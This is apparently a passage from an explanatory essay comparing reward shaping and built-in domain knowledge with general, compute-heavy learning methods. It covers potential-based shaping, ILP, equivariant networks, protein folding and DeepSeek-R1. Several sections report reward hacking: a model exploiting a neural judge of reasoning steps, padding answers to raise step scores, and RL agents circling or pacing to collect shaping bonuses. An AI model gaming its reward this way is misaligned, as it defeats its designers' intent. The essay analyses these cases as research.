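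Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) analyse this extreme case in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. With V* as the potential, the average reward for an action equals its *optimal advantage*, which measures how far the action falls short of the best one available. They prove that if the highest immediate reward in every state is 0, an agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward acts optimally, whatever the discount factor. If such a reward is already known, they point out, running a reinforcement learning algorithm on it wastes computation and experience, since the agent can simply pick the action with the highest reward in each state.

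The reward for matching a controller is 0 for the controller's command and −1 for any other, so here too one can read the policy from the reward without training.

The case is strongest here, because to write 0.81 next to state 1, the designer has to know that the goal is three steps away by the best route. That is obvious in a corridor, but in a realistic task, a designer who can write this Φ for every state has already solved the problem they wanted the learner to solve.

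### Shaping as a set of initial guesses

Many reinforcement learners keep a table of *Q-values*, each of which estimates the return from taking a certain action in a certain state and acting well afterwards. The table starts with initial values, often zeros, which the learner corrects as it gains experience.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners. One starts with all its Q-values at zero and receives potential-based shaping. The other receives no shaping but starts with every Q-value for state s set to the potential Φ(s). Each learner corrects a Q-value by comparing it with the reward just received plus γ times its best estimate for the next state. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's reward. The second learner's comparison includes the same extra amount, because its estimates start out higher by Φ(s′) for the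 next state and by Φ(s) for the current one. Given the same experiences, the two learners make the same corrections throughout.

The two learners' tables always differ by Φ(s) in every entry for a state s. Adding the same number to the value of every action in a state doesn't change which action looks best, or by how much. Most common methods of choosing actions depend only on the differences between those values, so the two learners behave the same way.

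In the corridor, the unshaped learner would begin with an estimate of 1 for both moves from state 3. Stepping right earns a reward of 1, so the estimate for that move stays the same. If the learner steps left, it lowers its estimate for that move towards 0.81. The difference of 0.19 equals the penalty in the table above.

By Wiewiora's result, potential-based shaping is an inductive bias in the strict sense, because the designer could write it into the table before the agent has any data. The bias is soft, so experience can override it. According to Knox's slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Sutton and Barto's textbook recommends keeping hints about behaviour out of the reward and putting them in the initial policy or initial values instead. For a learner with a table, potential-based shaping is equivalent to doing this. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the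 equivalence also holds for neural networks, where changing one estimate changes many others.

The initial Q-values can also make a perfect potential much less useful. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, with the optimal values as the potential. When the Q-values started at zero, the agent soon learned a good route, and starting them 0.01 away from zero gave steadier results. When they started at 1 or −1, the agent had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. With a start of 1, every untried action looks better than the right one, so the agent has to try them all, perhaps many times. With a start of −1, a poor action can look good just because the agent tried it early.

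The agent may fail to learn from even a perfect reward, but I don't think this shows that such a reward differs from a policy in how much of the work the designer does.

 The correct value of every square was in the reward from the start, and the trouble came from the numbers in the learner's table.

### A bonus that changes the task

Most designers who want to encourage progress start with something simpler than a potential, such as giving the agent a bonus b for each step to the right and leaving everything else unchanged. With b = 0.2, the agent goes to the goal. From state 2, finishing the corridor is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.28, while stepping right and back forever earns the bonus on every other step and is worth 0.2 ÷ 0.19, or about 1.05.

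With a bonus of b = 0.3, finishing from state 2 is worth 1.47, but pacing between states 2 and 3 is worth 1.58. Even in state 3, one step from the goal, turning back is worth 1.42 and finishing only 1.30. The best policy is to walk to state 3 and then pace between states 2 and 3 forever, never reaching the goal. The switch from finishing to pacing happens at a bonus of about 0.27, a threshold that doesn't appear anywhere in the reward code.

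*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes similar behaviour in an agent learning to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters" around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). On each lap, it earned rewards while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

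When shaping rewards come from a potential, a learner gains nothing by going in circles. Suppose the corridor's designer sets the potential Φ to 0.3 times the state number, and to 0 at the goal. A step right from state 2 then earns 0.21, and the step back earns −0.36. From state 2, pacing forever is worth −0.6 and finishing is worth 0.3. The difference is 0.9, the same as without shaping.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward isn't potential-based, there is some combination of environment and ordinary reward for which adding it makes a wrong policy optimal. Jenner and colleagues later showed that this remains true even if the designer can rule out many possible environments. A bonus that isn't potential-based can still be harmless in a particular task. The bonus of 0.2 causes no trouble in a corridor with a reward of 1 at the end, but if that reward were 0.7, the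 agent would pace. A designer therefore needs to know something about the task to be sure that such a bonus is safe, which isn't necessary with a potential.

The same problem can affect the reward for copying a controller. Suppose the controller always steps right, and the designer gives a reward of 1 for each matching action instead of deducting 1 for each mismatch. From state 3, finishing gives a return of 1, but turning back and pacing gives 4.74. Knox's slides include a similar comparison on a grid, where rewarding each action towards the goal turns the task into taking as many such actions as possible.

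These failures complicate the claim that a detailed reward is a policy in another form. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted the agent to ride towards the goal, but the optimal policy under the reward they wrote was to ride in circles. An engineer who wrote "steer towards the goal" directly into a controller would not have had this problem. Writing a reward can be an indirect way of programming, and the designer may not know what the program does until the agent has learned it.

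### How much a weak potential leaves to learn

The corridor's perfect potential is an extreme case, and most potentials contain much less information. To weaken a potential, the designer has to leave out information about which states are better. Making the numbers smaller isn't enough. If the designer halves every value in the corridor, steps left still earn less than 0 and steps right never do, so the agent can still tell which way to go.

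For instance, the designer might know only that state 3 is good, and give it a potential of 0.5 and every other state a potential of 0. In state 2, a step right then earns 0.45 and a step left earns 0. In states 0 and 1, both moves earn 0, so the agent has to discover that it should go right.

A potential can point the wrong way. If state 0 has a potential of 1 and the others have 0, a step left from state 1 earns 0.9 immediately, while a step right earns nothing. An agent that looks only one step ahead will go left. But it then loses that gain whether it stays in state 0 or leaves, and over the whole run, going right from state 1 is worth 0.81, against 0.66 for going left and coming back. With enough experience, a learner that converges on the best policy will go right despite the designer's mistake. It could not overcome the mistake in the bonus of 0.3, because that bonus was part of what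 the agent was trying to maximise.

How much of the solution a potential contains also depends on the task. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues used a grid where each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Klassen describes the potential as minus the distance to the goal, counted in squares, divided by 0.8. On an open grid, this is close to the optimal value, so it contains most of the solution. With walls across the grid, the same formula would be only a rough hint and would sometimes lead the agent into a dead end.

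In another experiment, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. One potential rose by a fixed amount with each flag collected and was flat in between. It contained the order of the flags, which was already part of the task, and a rough guess at the length of the trip, but not the location of any flag or a route to it. Laud and DeJong note that Ng and colleagues found faster learning with shaping in their experiments. Yet an agent that looked only one step ahead would get no guidance from the flag potential until it was next to the flag it needed, so it would still have to learn nearly all of the route by itself.

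## The case that strong built-in knowledge is worth its price

People who build a lot of knowledge into their learners can accept most of these criticisms and still defend the practice. Every learner needs some bias. If the designer already knows something true about the problem, making the learner rediscover it uses data and computation without producing anything new, and sometimes the data needed to rediscover it don't exist.

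In Quanta Magazine's *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI* (2025), Miles Cranmer said that machine learning does well with massive amounts of data, but "for problems that have very few examples it sucks". His software, PySR, learns equations that fit a data set. He described restricting it to symbolic mathematics as a bias toward the ideas physicists have already used to build physics.

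Cropper and colleagues make a similar case for ILP. In one of their examples, the system gets three words and the last letter of each: "machine" and e, "learning" and g, "algorithm" and m. With some background knowledge about lists, it can learn a program equivalent to this one:

```
last(Word,Letter) :- head(Word,Letter), tail(Word,Rest), empty(Rest).
last(Word,Letter) :- tail(Word,Rest), last(Rest,Letter).
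```

Here `head` gives the first letter of a word and `tail` gives the rest. The top rule handles words of one letter, and the other rule drops a letter and starts again, so the program works for words of any length. ILP systems can often generalise from a single example, which Cropper and colleagues attribute to the strong bias that background knowledge provides. But they add that irrelevant background knowledge makes learning worse, and that a system called Forgetgol can learn from fewer examples because it deletes some of what it has learned.

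### Learning what the examples leave out

Evans and Grefenstette ran two experiments in 2017 that show the benefit of a strong bias. In one, ∂ILP received two images of handwritten digits and had to decide whether the left number was smaller than the right. They withheld some pairs of numbers from training completely, so that, for example, no image of a 2 ever appeared to the left of a 4. A small neural network solved the task when it was trained on every pair, but got steadily worse as they withheld more. Training on 2 < 3 and 3 < 4 gave it no way to compare 2 with 4. ∂ILP remained accurate with 70% of the pairs withheld, although some of its runs failed even with none withheld.

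∂ILP started with more knowledge than the network. As in the task about even numbers, Evans and Grefenstette had given it the successor relation, and one of its solutions defined "less than" as the transitive closure of that relation. The network had to work out the order of the digits from the labelled pairs. A defender of built-in knowledge would say that ∂ILP should have this advantage, because everyone knows the order of the digits and there is no reason to withhold it.

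The other experiment used the children's game Fizz-Buzz, in which players count upwards and replace multiples of 3 with "Fizz" and multiples of 5 with "Buzz". For Fizz, ∂ILP saw only the numbers 0 to 6, and it found this program:

```
fizz(X) :- zero(X).
fizz(X) :- fizz(Y), pred1(Y,X).
pred1(X,Y) :- succ(X,Z), pred2(Z,Y).
pred2(X,Y) :- succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y).
```

The helper `pred2` adds 2 and `pred1` adds 3, so the program is correct for every whole number. The programmer Joel Grus had trained a neural network on the numbers from 100 to 1024, and in every run it failed on those below 100. Evans and Grefenstette call ∂ILP "doomed to generalise" because its rules contain only variables and no particular numbers, so it cannot memorise cases one by one.

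To achieve this, they told the system that Fizz needed two helpers, each relating two numbers. They taught Fizz before Buzz and passed on both helpers, so Buzz needed only one more, which adds 3 and then 2. A program of this kind that started from the successor relation alone would need three helpers. Even so, only 10% of runs succeeded on Fizz and 14% on Buzz, though they report 30% for Buzz elsewhere.

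They handle the low success rate by running the system many times and keeping the result that best fits the training examples. If one run in ten succeeds, the chance that 100 runs all fail is less than 1 in 30,000. This takes 100 times the computation, and it works only if a rule that fits the training examples also fits new ones. The language bias makes that likely when the true rule is simple and general.

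Both tasks are tiny, and the networks were weak baselines even in 2017. The experiments show that correct knowledge can replace a lot of data, but they don't show how a large modern network would compare.

### Symmetries and conservation laws

In physics and chemistry, designers often build in a *symmetry*. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy the same and rotates the forces on its atoms with it. A network that always behaves this way is *equivariant* under rotation, written f(g·x) = g·f(x), where x is the input, g is a rotation and f is the network. An ordinary network has to learn this property from molecules at many angles, whereas an equivariant one has it before training starts.

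One way to do this is to give the network only quantities that rotation doesn't change. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) compares networks that estimate the effects of turbulence too fine for a simulation's grid to capture. An ordinary network receives nine numbers describing how velocity changes from place to place, while the equivariant one receives four that don't depend on the viewing angle.

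Designers can build in conservation of energy too. A simulated molecule may gain energy without any source if a network predicts the forces on it directly. If the network instead predicts the molecule's potential energy, and the program calculates the forces from the slope of that energy, the total energy stays constant apart from small numerical errors.

Building in a symmetry can still leave much to learn. The positions of two atoms take six coordinates, but if shifting or rotating the pair doesn't change its energy, the energy can depend only on the distance r between them. This rules out a huge number of functions, but the learner still has to find the right function of r, and the symmetry gives no reason to prefer 1/r to 1/r² or any other. The symmetries also remove a smaller share of the coordinates as molecules grow. Ten atoms have 30 coordinates, and the same symmetries remove only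 six.

### What symmetry saves

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict where simulated solid objects would be a moment later as they fell and collided. An equivariant transformer had about half the error of an ordinary one at every compute budget they tried, over a thousandfold range.

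According to Brehmer and colleagues' fitted curve, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its error. But they measured compute by a theoretical count of arithmetic operations, and networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. The equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently, so most of its advantage could disappear in practice. The ordinary network also had some built-in knowledge, because the researchers made both networks move each object as a rigid whole. This improved the results substantially in early tests.

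The equivariant network's lead was larger when there was less training data. The ordinary network caught up when Brehmer and colleagues applied random rotations and other symmetries to its training examples (*data augmentation*) and trained it on them for thousands of passes.

Augmentation doesn't always make an ordinary network as accurate as an equivariant one. *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026) tested networks that predict from images how molecules line up. Augmentation helped every ordinary network, but the equivariant ones still did better. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), an equivariant network reached the target accuracy under conditions where an augmented one never did. But the equivariant network in effect averaged over all the transformed versions of each test input, while the augmented one processed each input once, so some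 of the difference may come from the extra computation.

### Molecules at larger scale

The advantage of building geometry into networks that model molecules may grow with scale. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) tested the belief, known from Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, that large networks can learn geometric structure themselves. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million examples to predict energies and forces. Each network's error fell in proportion to C^(−γ), where C is the compute used, so a larger γ means that error falls faster as compute grows.

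| Network | Built-in geometry | Exponent γ | Extra compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No rotation symmetry | 0.142 | about 130 times |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | about 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | about 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed directional features that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | about 6 times |

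Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers shouldn't leave symmetry for the network to discover, especially at scale. Unlike building the symmetry in, penalizing an ordinary network for breaking it didn't change the network's exponent, and it made training take six times as much compute.

The table is stronger evidence for built-in geometry than for symmetry alone. The last three networks all have rotation symmetry, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. Much of the improvement must come from how much geometric detail they carry, or from other differences in design. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also found a better exponent when they gave eSEN finer directional features, although eSEN was equivariant either way. Every network in the study was small enough to train on a single graphics chip.

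They left out ordinary transformers, which had been unstable in their trials. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, got one to work. They adapted the design of the language model Llama 2 and gave it each atom's coordinates, with no built-in rotation symmetry and no list of which atoms were neighbours. With a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), it was competitive in accuracy with a six-million-parameter eSEN trained on the same data with the same theoretical amount of compute. It also trained and ran faster, because current chips and software suit transformers well.

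The transformer learned rotation symmetry closely but not exactly. When Kreiman and colleagues rotated a molecule, the predicted forces turned with it, and their average cosine similarity was above 0.99. A similarity of 1 would be perfect, and 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about eight degrees. In the transformer's early layers, the influence of one atom on another fell off at 6 to 12 ångströms, about where designers usually set the cutoff by hand. In simulations of ten molecules, its error in the distances between atoms, measured against a larger model, was 0.040, compared with 0.065 and 0.077 for two versions of eSEN.

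The transformer did not learn conservation of energy from the data in the same way. In simulations of five molecules, energy drifted badly when a model predicted forces directly. Kreiman and colleagues argue that a network can learn its physics from data, but they built this law in by fine-tuning the transformer to derive forces from energy. It then conserved energy, though training became less stable. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh suggest the same sequence for their own networks, starting with direct predictions, which take less compute, and adding the conservation law afterwards.

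These two studies can both be right. The exponent of 0.142 may describe one ordinary design rather than every network without built-in symmetry. Kreiman and colleagues compared the transformer with eSEN at only one compute budget, so their result doesn't show which would be ahead with ten times as much compute.

### Proteins

AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, became the best-known success for built-in knowledge in 2021. Its designers gave it rotation symmetry, information from related proteins, and *triangle operations*, which update what the network has computed about two amino acids by using their relationships to a third. According to *SeedFold* (2025), the part of AlphaFold 3 that produces the structure no longer has the built-in symmetry. The triangle operations have lasted longer. *Triangles Are All You Need* (Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues,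 2026) still counts them as core operations in protein models, even though the computation they require grows with the cube of the protein's length, so a protein twice as long takes eight times as much. The paper proposes a replacement whose computation grows only slightly faster than the square of the length.

*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) removed the symmetry, the triangles and the related proteins, and trained a transformer on randomly rotated structures. The table gives average TM-scores, which measure how well the overall predicted shape matches the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. CASP14 is the harder test.

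| Model | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 0.803 | 0.611 |

AlphaFold2 has a large lead on CASP14, but it also uses related proteins as input, so the lead can't be credited to triangles and symmetry alone. ESMFold is a fairer comparison because it and SimpleFold both get their sequence information from a protein language model. SimpleFold does slightly worse than ESMFold on one test and slightly better on the other. This suggests that a designer can now do without most of the specialised machinery.

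However, much of SimpleFold's training data came from models that used that machinery. Its largest version trained on about 160,000 experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and nearly nine million structures predicted by earlier folding models. The knowledge designers built into those models reached SimpleFold through the data. Experimental structures alone might not have been enough.

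### Which biases contain the answer?

Defenders of strong built-in knowledge rely heavily on the difference between a domain bias and a task-specific one. Rotation symmetry applies to small molecules, proteins and colliding blocks, but it doesn't specify the energy or shape of any of them. The metarules for transitive closure left the learner almost nothing to find. Someone who objects to such templates can therefore still support building in symmetry.

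This works for clear cases, but it combines the question of how many tasks a bias serves with the question of how much of the answer to the present task it contains. Suppose the designer of a legged robot supplies a low-level controller that takes the desired joint angles and works out the force for each motor. This controller is useful for almost anything the robot might do, but it doesn't contain a way of walking. The designer might go further and supply a controller that takes a direction and a speed, and walks. This is a domain bias if the robot has to deliver parcels, since it still has to learn where to go, but it is the whole answer if the task is to learn to walk.

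Triangle operations are useful for little besides predicting the structures of proteins and similar molecules, so they look task-specific if we count the tasks they serve, but they don't contain any protein's shape. If the concern is that the designer has already written the solution, how much of the answer a bias contains matters more than how many tasks it serves.

The Buzz curriculum falls somewhere in between. Evans and Grefenstette didn't write the answer to Buzz, but they made it easy to find by supplying steps of 1, 2 and 3. A single helper that chains two of these steps can add any number from 2 to 6, so the same set-up would work for divisibility by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, but not by 7.

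Even a domain bias depends on someone's judgement of the domain. Colliding objects have full rotation symmetry only if the direction of gravity turns with them, so Brehmer and colleagues had to treat that direction as part of the input. Building the same symmetry into a model that reads handwritten digits would be a mistake, because an upside-down 6 is a 9.

Some built-in domain knowledge also turns out to be unnecessary. In the digit experiments, Evans and Grefenstette fixed in advance which number each output of the image recogniser represented. They regarded this as knowledge of the domain rather than of any one task, but would have preferred the system to learn it. In further runs, they left this mapping for the system to learn. When the task was to find the number before a given one, it learned to read each digit n as 9 − n, which let it use the successor relation it already had.

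## The case for general methods and more computation

Kreiman and colleagues' transformer learned from data most of the geometry that other designers put in by hand. Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives reason to expect results like this. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. People cite the essay for several claims, some much better supported than others.

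### History, cause and advice

The historical claim is that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Later the gains level off and the built-in knowledge gets in the way, until somebody does better with learning or *search*, which means working through large numbers of possibilities. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same pattern occurred in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

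Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan as if the amount available were fixed. If it were fixed, adding expert knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But adding it takes time away from work on general methods, and tends to complicate the program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

His advice is to stop building in simple accounts of space, objects or symmetries, and to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such things. The history he cites does not fully support this advice. He counts computer vision among the successes of general methods, and says its modern networks have discarded hand-made features and use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. But convolution is itself a built-in symmetry. It applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so an object produces the same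 response wherever it appears.

Sutton has since stated the lesson more mildly. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called it an empirical observation about one period of history that need not hold for the next 70 years. In 2026, on Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said there was "nothing wrong with prior knowledge", and that a learner could start with some and gain more. He thinks the conflict between prior knowledge and learning arises in practice, because people who are fond of their own knowledge want it to win. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly, but that he was speculating about why.

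### How long a head start lasts

Suppose a designer's knowledge makes a system 100 times cheaper to train. If the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, as Sutton assumed in 2026, then in ten years a rival without that knowledge can get the same result for what the designer pays today. But the designer's costs fall at the same rate, so the designer's system is still 100 times cheaper to train. Falling costs alone don't remove the advantage, so Sutton's argument also depends on the claim that the benefit of built-in knowledge levels off.

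Whether built-in knowledge keeps helping as computation grows probably depends on how accurate it is. A restriction that holds exactly, such as the rotation symmetry of a molecule's energy, never excludes the right answer, and in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments the benefit of built-in geometry grew with scale. A rule of thumb about good chess positions is only roughly right, and if it is built in as a hard restriction, no amount of data will correct it. Most of Sutton's historical cases involve approximate knowledge of this kind.

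The rate at which computation grows matters as well. In *A Better Lesson*, published days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about 133 years. Increased spending has since made up for some of the slowdown. According to an article on Econlib in February 2026, private AI investment in the United States may exceed $100 billion a year, and testing whether a method scales requires someone to pay for the computers. The article also noted that spending can't overcome limits on energy and data indefinitely.

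### Trying every template

Evans and Grefenstette ran an automatic search for templates on a cluster, a small example of replacing knowledge with computation. The search started with the simplest template and was meant to reach every other one eventually.

The difficulty is that a template has several settings, and each can grow without limit. If the program tries every value of one setting first, it never gets to the next. Evans and Grefenstette used Cantor's pairing function, which gives every pair of whole numbers its own place on a single list:

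π(a, b) = (a + b)(a + b + 1)/2 + b

The list begins (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (2,0), (1,1), (0,2) and eventually includes every pair. Applying the function again to its own results produces a list of triples, quadruples and so on, so one list can cover every template.

Reaching a suitable template "sooner or later" can take a very long time. Suppose a template has four settings and the right value for each is 3. Pairing the settings two by two puts that template at number 1,200 in the search order. With eight settings, all at 3, the template is at number 2,882,400. A single failed run doesn't rule out a template either, since ∂ILP found the rule for Fizz in only a tenth of its runs even with a suitable template. Evans and Grefenstette described the search as requiring "a massive amount of computation" and said they would look for a less brute-force approach.

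The search also didn't eliminate the language bias. Every rule still had two conditions, and no predicate could take more than two arguments. Evans and Grefenstette limited the number of arguments because ∂ILP uses so much memory, so more computation could have loosened that part of the bias directly. But somebody would still have to choose the background predicates, and so decide what information the system starts with.

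### Rewarding only the final answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) is the best-known recent case. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a language model that had learned to predict text and trained it to reason, using questions in mathematics, coding and logic. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked whether each final result was correct, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. The model was rewarded for correct results and for laying out its answers properly, but not for the reasoning itself.

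The training method, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* or GRPO, compares each answer with the other 15:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of those rewards)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and all have the proper layout, each right answer gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and it applies the same A to every word of an answer, useful or not.

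Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, the model produced about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

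DeepSeek-AI had also tried rewarding intermediate steps, the equivalent of the dense rewards described earlier. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company gave up for several reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness. If another neural network judges the steps, the model learns to get high scores from that network instead of reasoning better, which is known as *reward hacking*. Retraining the judge in response makes training more complicated.

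The company dropped tree search for a related reason, which fits Sutton's account less well because search is one of the two methods he favours. The search needed a *value model*, a network that estimates from a partial answer how good the finished one will be, and DeepSeek-AI found this hard to train. Sutton thinks an agent should get its intermediate rewards from such estimates, which GRPO does not use. In chess, he told Patel, capturing a piece raises the player's estimate of winning, and the rise immediately reinforces the move. The agent learns from r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is its own estimate of each state's value. This has the same form as potential-based shaping, with a learned V in place of the designer's Φ.

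DeepSeek-AI suspected that human examples of reasoning would hold the model back, and its results partly support this. A version trained on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with 77.9% for reinforcement learning alone, a drop DeepSeek-AI attributed to the small number of examples. But starting with human knowledge and then scaling up didn't turn out badly in this case. Reinforcement learning on top of those examples raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished model, after further rounds of both, reached 79.8%. It also followed instructions far better, scoring 83.3% on a standard test, compared with 46.6% for the model trained with reinforcement learning alone.

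### What rewards for steps are good for

Researchers still use step-level rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual trade-off. Checking only the final answer is easy but doesn't show which step went wrong. Scoring each step gives more feedback, but the scores are harder to collect and easier to exploit. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) defines the step-level reward as the proportion of correct steps and notes that it encourages reasoning that mirrors the reference solution. Such a reward puts the designer's method back into the learner.

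The weakness of GRPO is that if all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the reward. If the model gets a question right 15% of the time, this happens in 0.85¹⁶, or about 7%, of groups. If it gets a question right once in a thousand tries, this happens in 98%. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured how often this occurs in two small language models. On one set of problems, between 42% and 46% of questions produced only wrong answers. On a harder set, about 80% did, and one pass of training hardly changed that.

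Agrawal and colleagues use the step scores only for questions where every answer is wrong. Each step then gets credit for its own score and those of all later steps, compared with the average for the question. When a question has both right and wrong answers, the checker alone determines the reward. Average accuracy on six tests rose by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger. When they instead trained directly on the combined step scores, those scores went up but the number of correct answers stayed flat.

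They prove that adding the same amount to all the summed scores for a question gives the model no advantage. The proof doesn't cover a stylistic habit that adds a little to the score of every step. Such a habit raises the sums more for answers with more steps, so the model could still gain by padding its answers. The bonus for each step to the right in the corridor caused much the same problem.

Other methods also make the rewards for reasoning depend on the final result. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from final results so that nobody has to label steps, and a method for code that rewards good reasoning only if the program works. DeepSeek-AI's conclusion that learned step rewards inevitably lead to hacking therefore looks too strong as a general rule. But Agrawal and colleagues' models had 1.5 and 7 billion parameters,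 while DeepSeek-AI's had 671 billion, and a larger model may be able to exploit a judge that a smaller one can't.

### Whose knowledge?

DeepSeek-R1 could learn from checked answers because some of its answers were already correct. Earlier training on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, much of it mathematics and code, had made this possible. DeepSeek-AI says this text included a large amount of worked reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. A model that started with random settings would almost never have produced a correct answer, so GRPO would have had nothing to reinforce.

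*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) makes a similar objection. Sutton's essay is about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, and doesn't mention the people who wrote the training data. A program can generate as many chess games as needed, but somebody has to write a text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Rogers also points out that developers now choose training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks, and compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of language rules by hand. She concludes that scaling has increased the dependence on human knowledge while giving researchers less control over it.

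Sutton largely agrees. He told Patel that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. In 2026 he called them both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, since they scaled very well but will reach the limits of the internet. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. He doesn't think artificial training data will help, and his co-founder Khurram Javed argued on the same podcast that human experts have to decide which artificial data are good. Rogers similarly argues in her slides that such data can teach a model the form of a summary but can't supply new facts to summarise.

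The objection is much weaker where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek-R1 learned from millions of its own answers, and the checker's results gave it information about each one that no person had written down. Rogers limits her conclusion to domains where human knowledge is a large part of what one is modelling. It therefore applies more to the customs of a particular profession than to mathematics, where an answer can be judged right or wrong without relying on what people have said about it.

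### Puzzles, chess engines and coding agents

In Chollet's ARC puzzles, the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, wrote dozens of grid operations by hand and had a program search through combinations of them. The program solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model that had trained on some of the public puzzles, scored 87.5% on a different hidden set.

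That result reportedly cost about $30,000 per puzzle, according to *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), and the organisers then began to list cost alongside accuracy. The paper contrasts it with a specialised model that had only 27 million parameters, was trained on a thousand ARC problems and was useless for anything else. This model scored 40.3%, which was lower than the general method's result but higher than those of some much larger general models of the time, and it used very little computation.

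The same essay offers chess as a counterexample to Sutton. Leela, a chess program, learned by playing itself on an enormous scale, starting with only the rules. The developers of Stockfish, a rival with a very efficient search, then replaced its human-designed method of judging positions with a learned network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's best. Stockfish overtook Leela, and it can run on a phone. This refutes the idea that the bigger network always wins, but it is consistent with Sutton's recommendation of search and learning, because Stockfish improved when it switched to learned judgement.

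Something similar has happened with *scaffolds*, the code around a language model that divides up its work and gives it tools. In 2024, researchers at Princeton built SWE-agent, which gave a model special commands for viewing and editing files so that it could fix bugs in real software. A year later, the same team released a version of about 100 lines that gives the model only an ordinary command line, and it fixed about two thirds of the bugs in a standard test. The special commands helped at first, but better models made most of them unnecessary, as Sutton would predict.

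### Where the design went

Brooks thinks Sutton counts only one kind of human ingenuity. People designed convolution to handle objects that can appear anywhere in a picture, and making a network learn to do this would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture and the training procedure, and put what they want the system to learn into the labels of huge data sets. He calls it "sleight of hand" to say that such systems succeed without human knowledge.

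Sutton replied in 2026 that he had never opposed clever algorithms, as long as they improve with more computation and not with more human input. The distinction is reasonable, but in making it he concedes most of what Brooks said. He even told Patel that when deep networks generalise well, it is because researchers tried different things until they found a representation that did.

One way to answer Brooks is to let machines design the algorithms too. In *Nature* in 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a reinforcement learning rule that a machine had discovered. People normally write the rule an agent uses to correct its estimates, such as the one for Q-values described earlier. Oh and colleagues instead used a second network, which determined how each agent's policy and predictions changed. They ran many agents in many environments and adjusted the second network to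 increase the agents' reward. The rule discovered using 57 Atari games beat the leading hand-designed rules on those games and also did well on games that weren't used to discover it. The researchers still chose the environments and the kinds of prediction an agent could make, but they made those choices once, for a rule that works on many tasks.

### What computation can't buy

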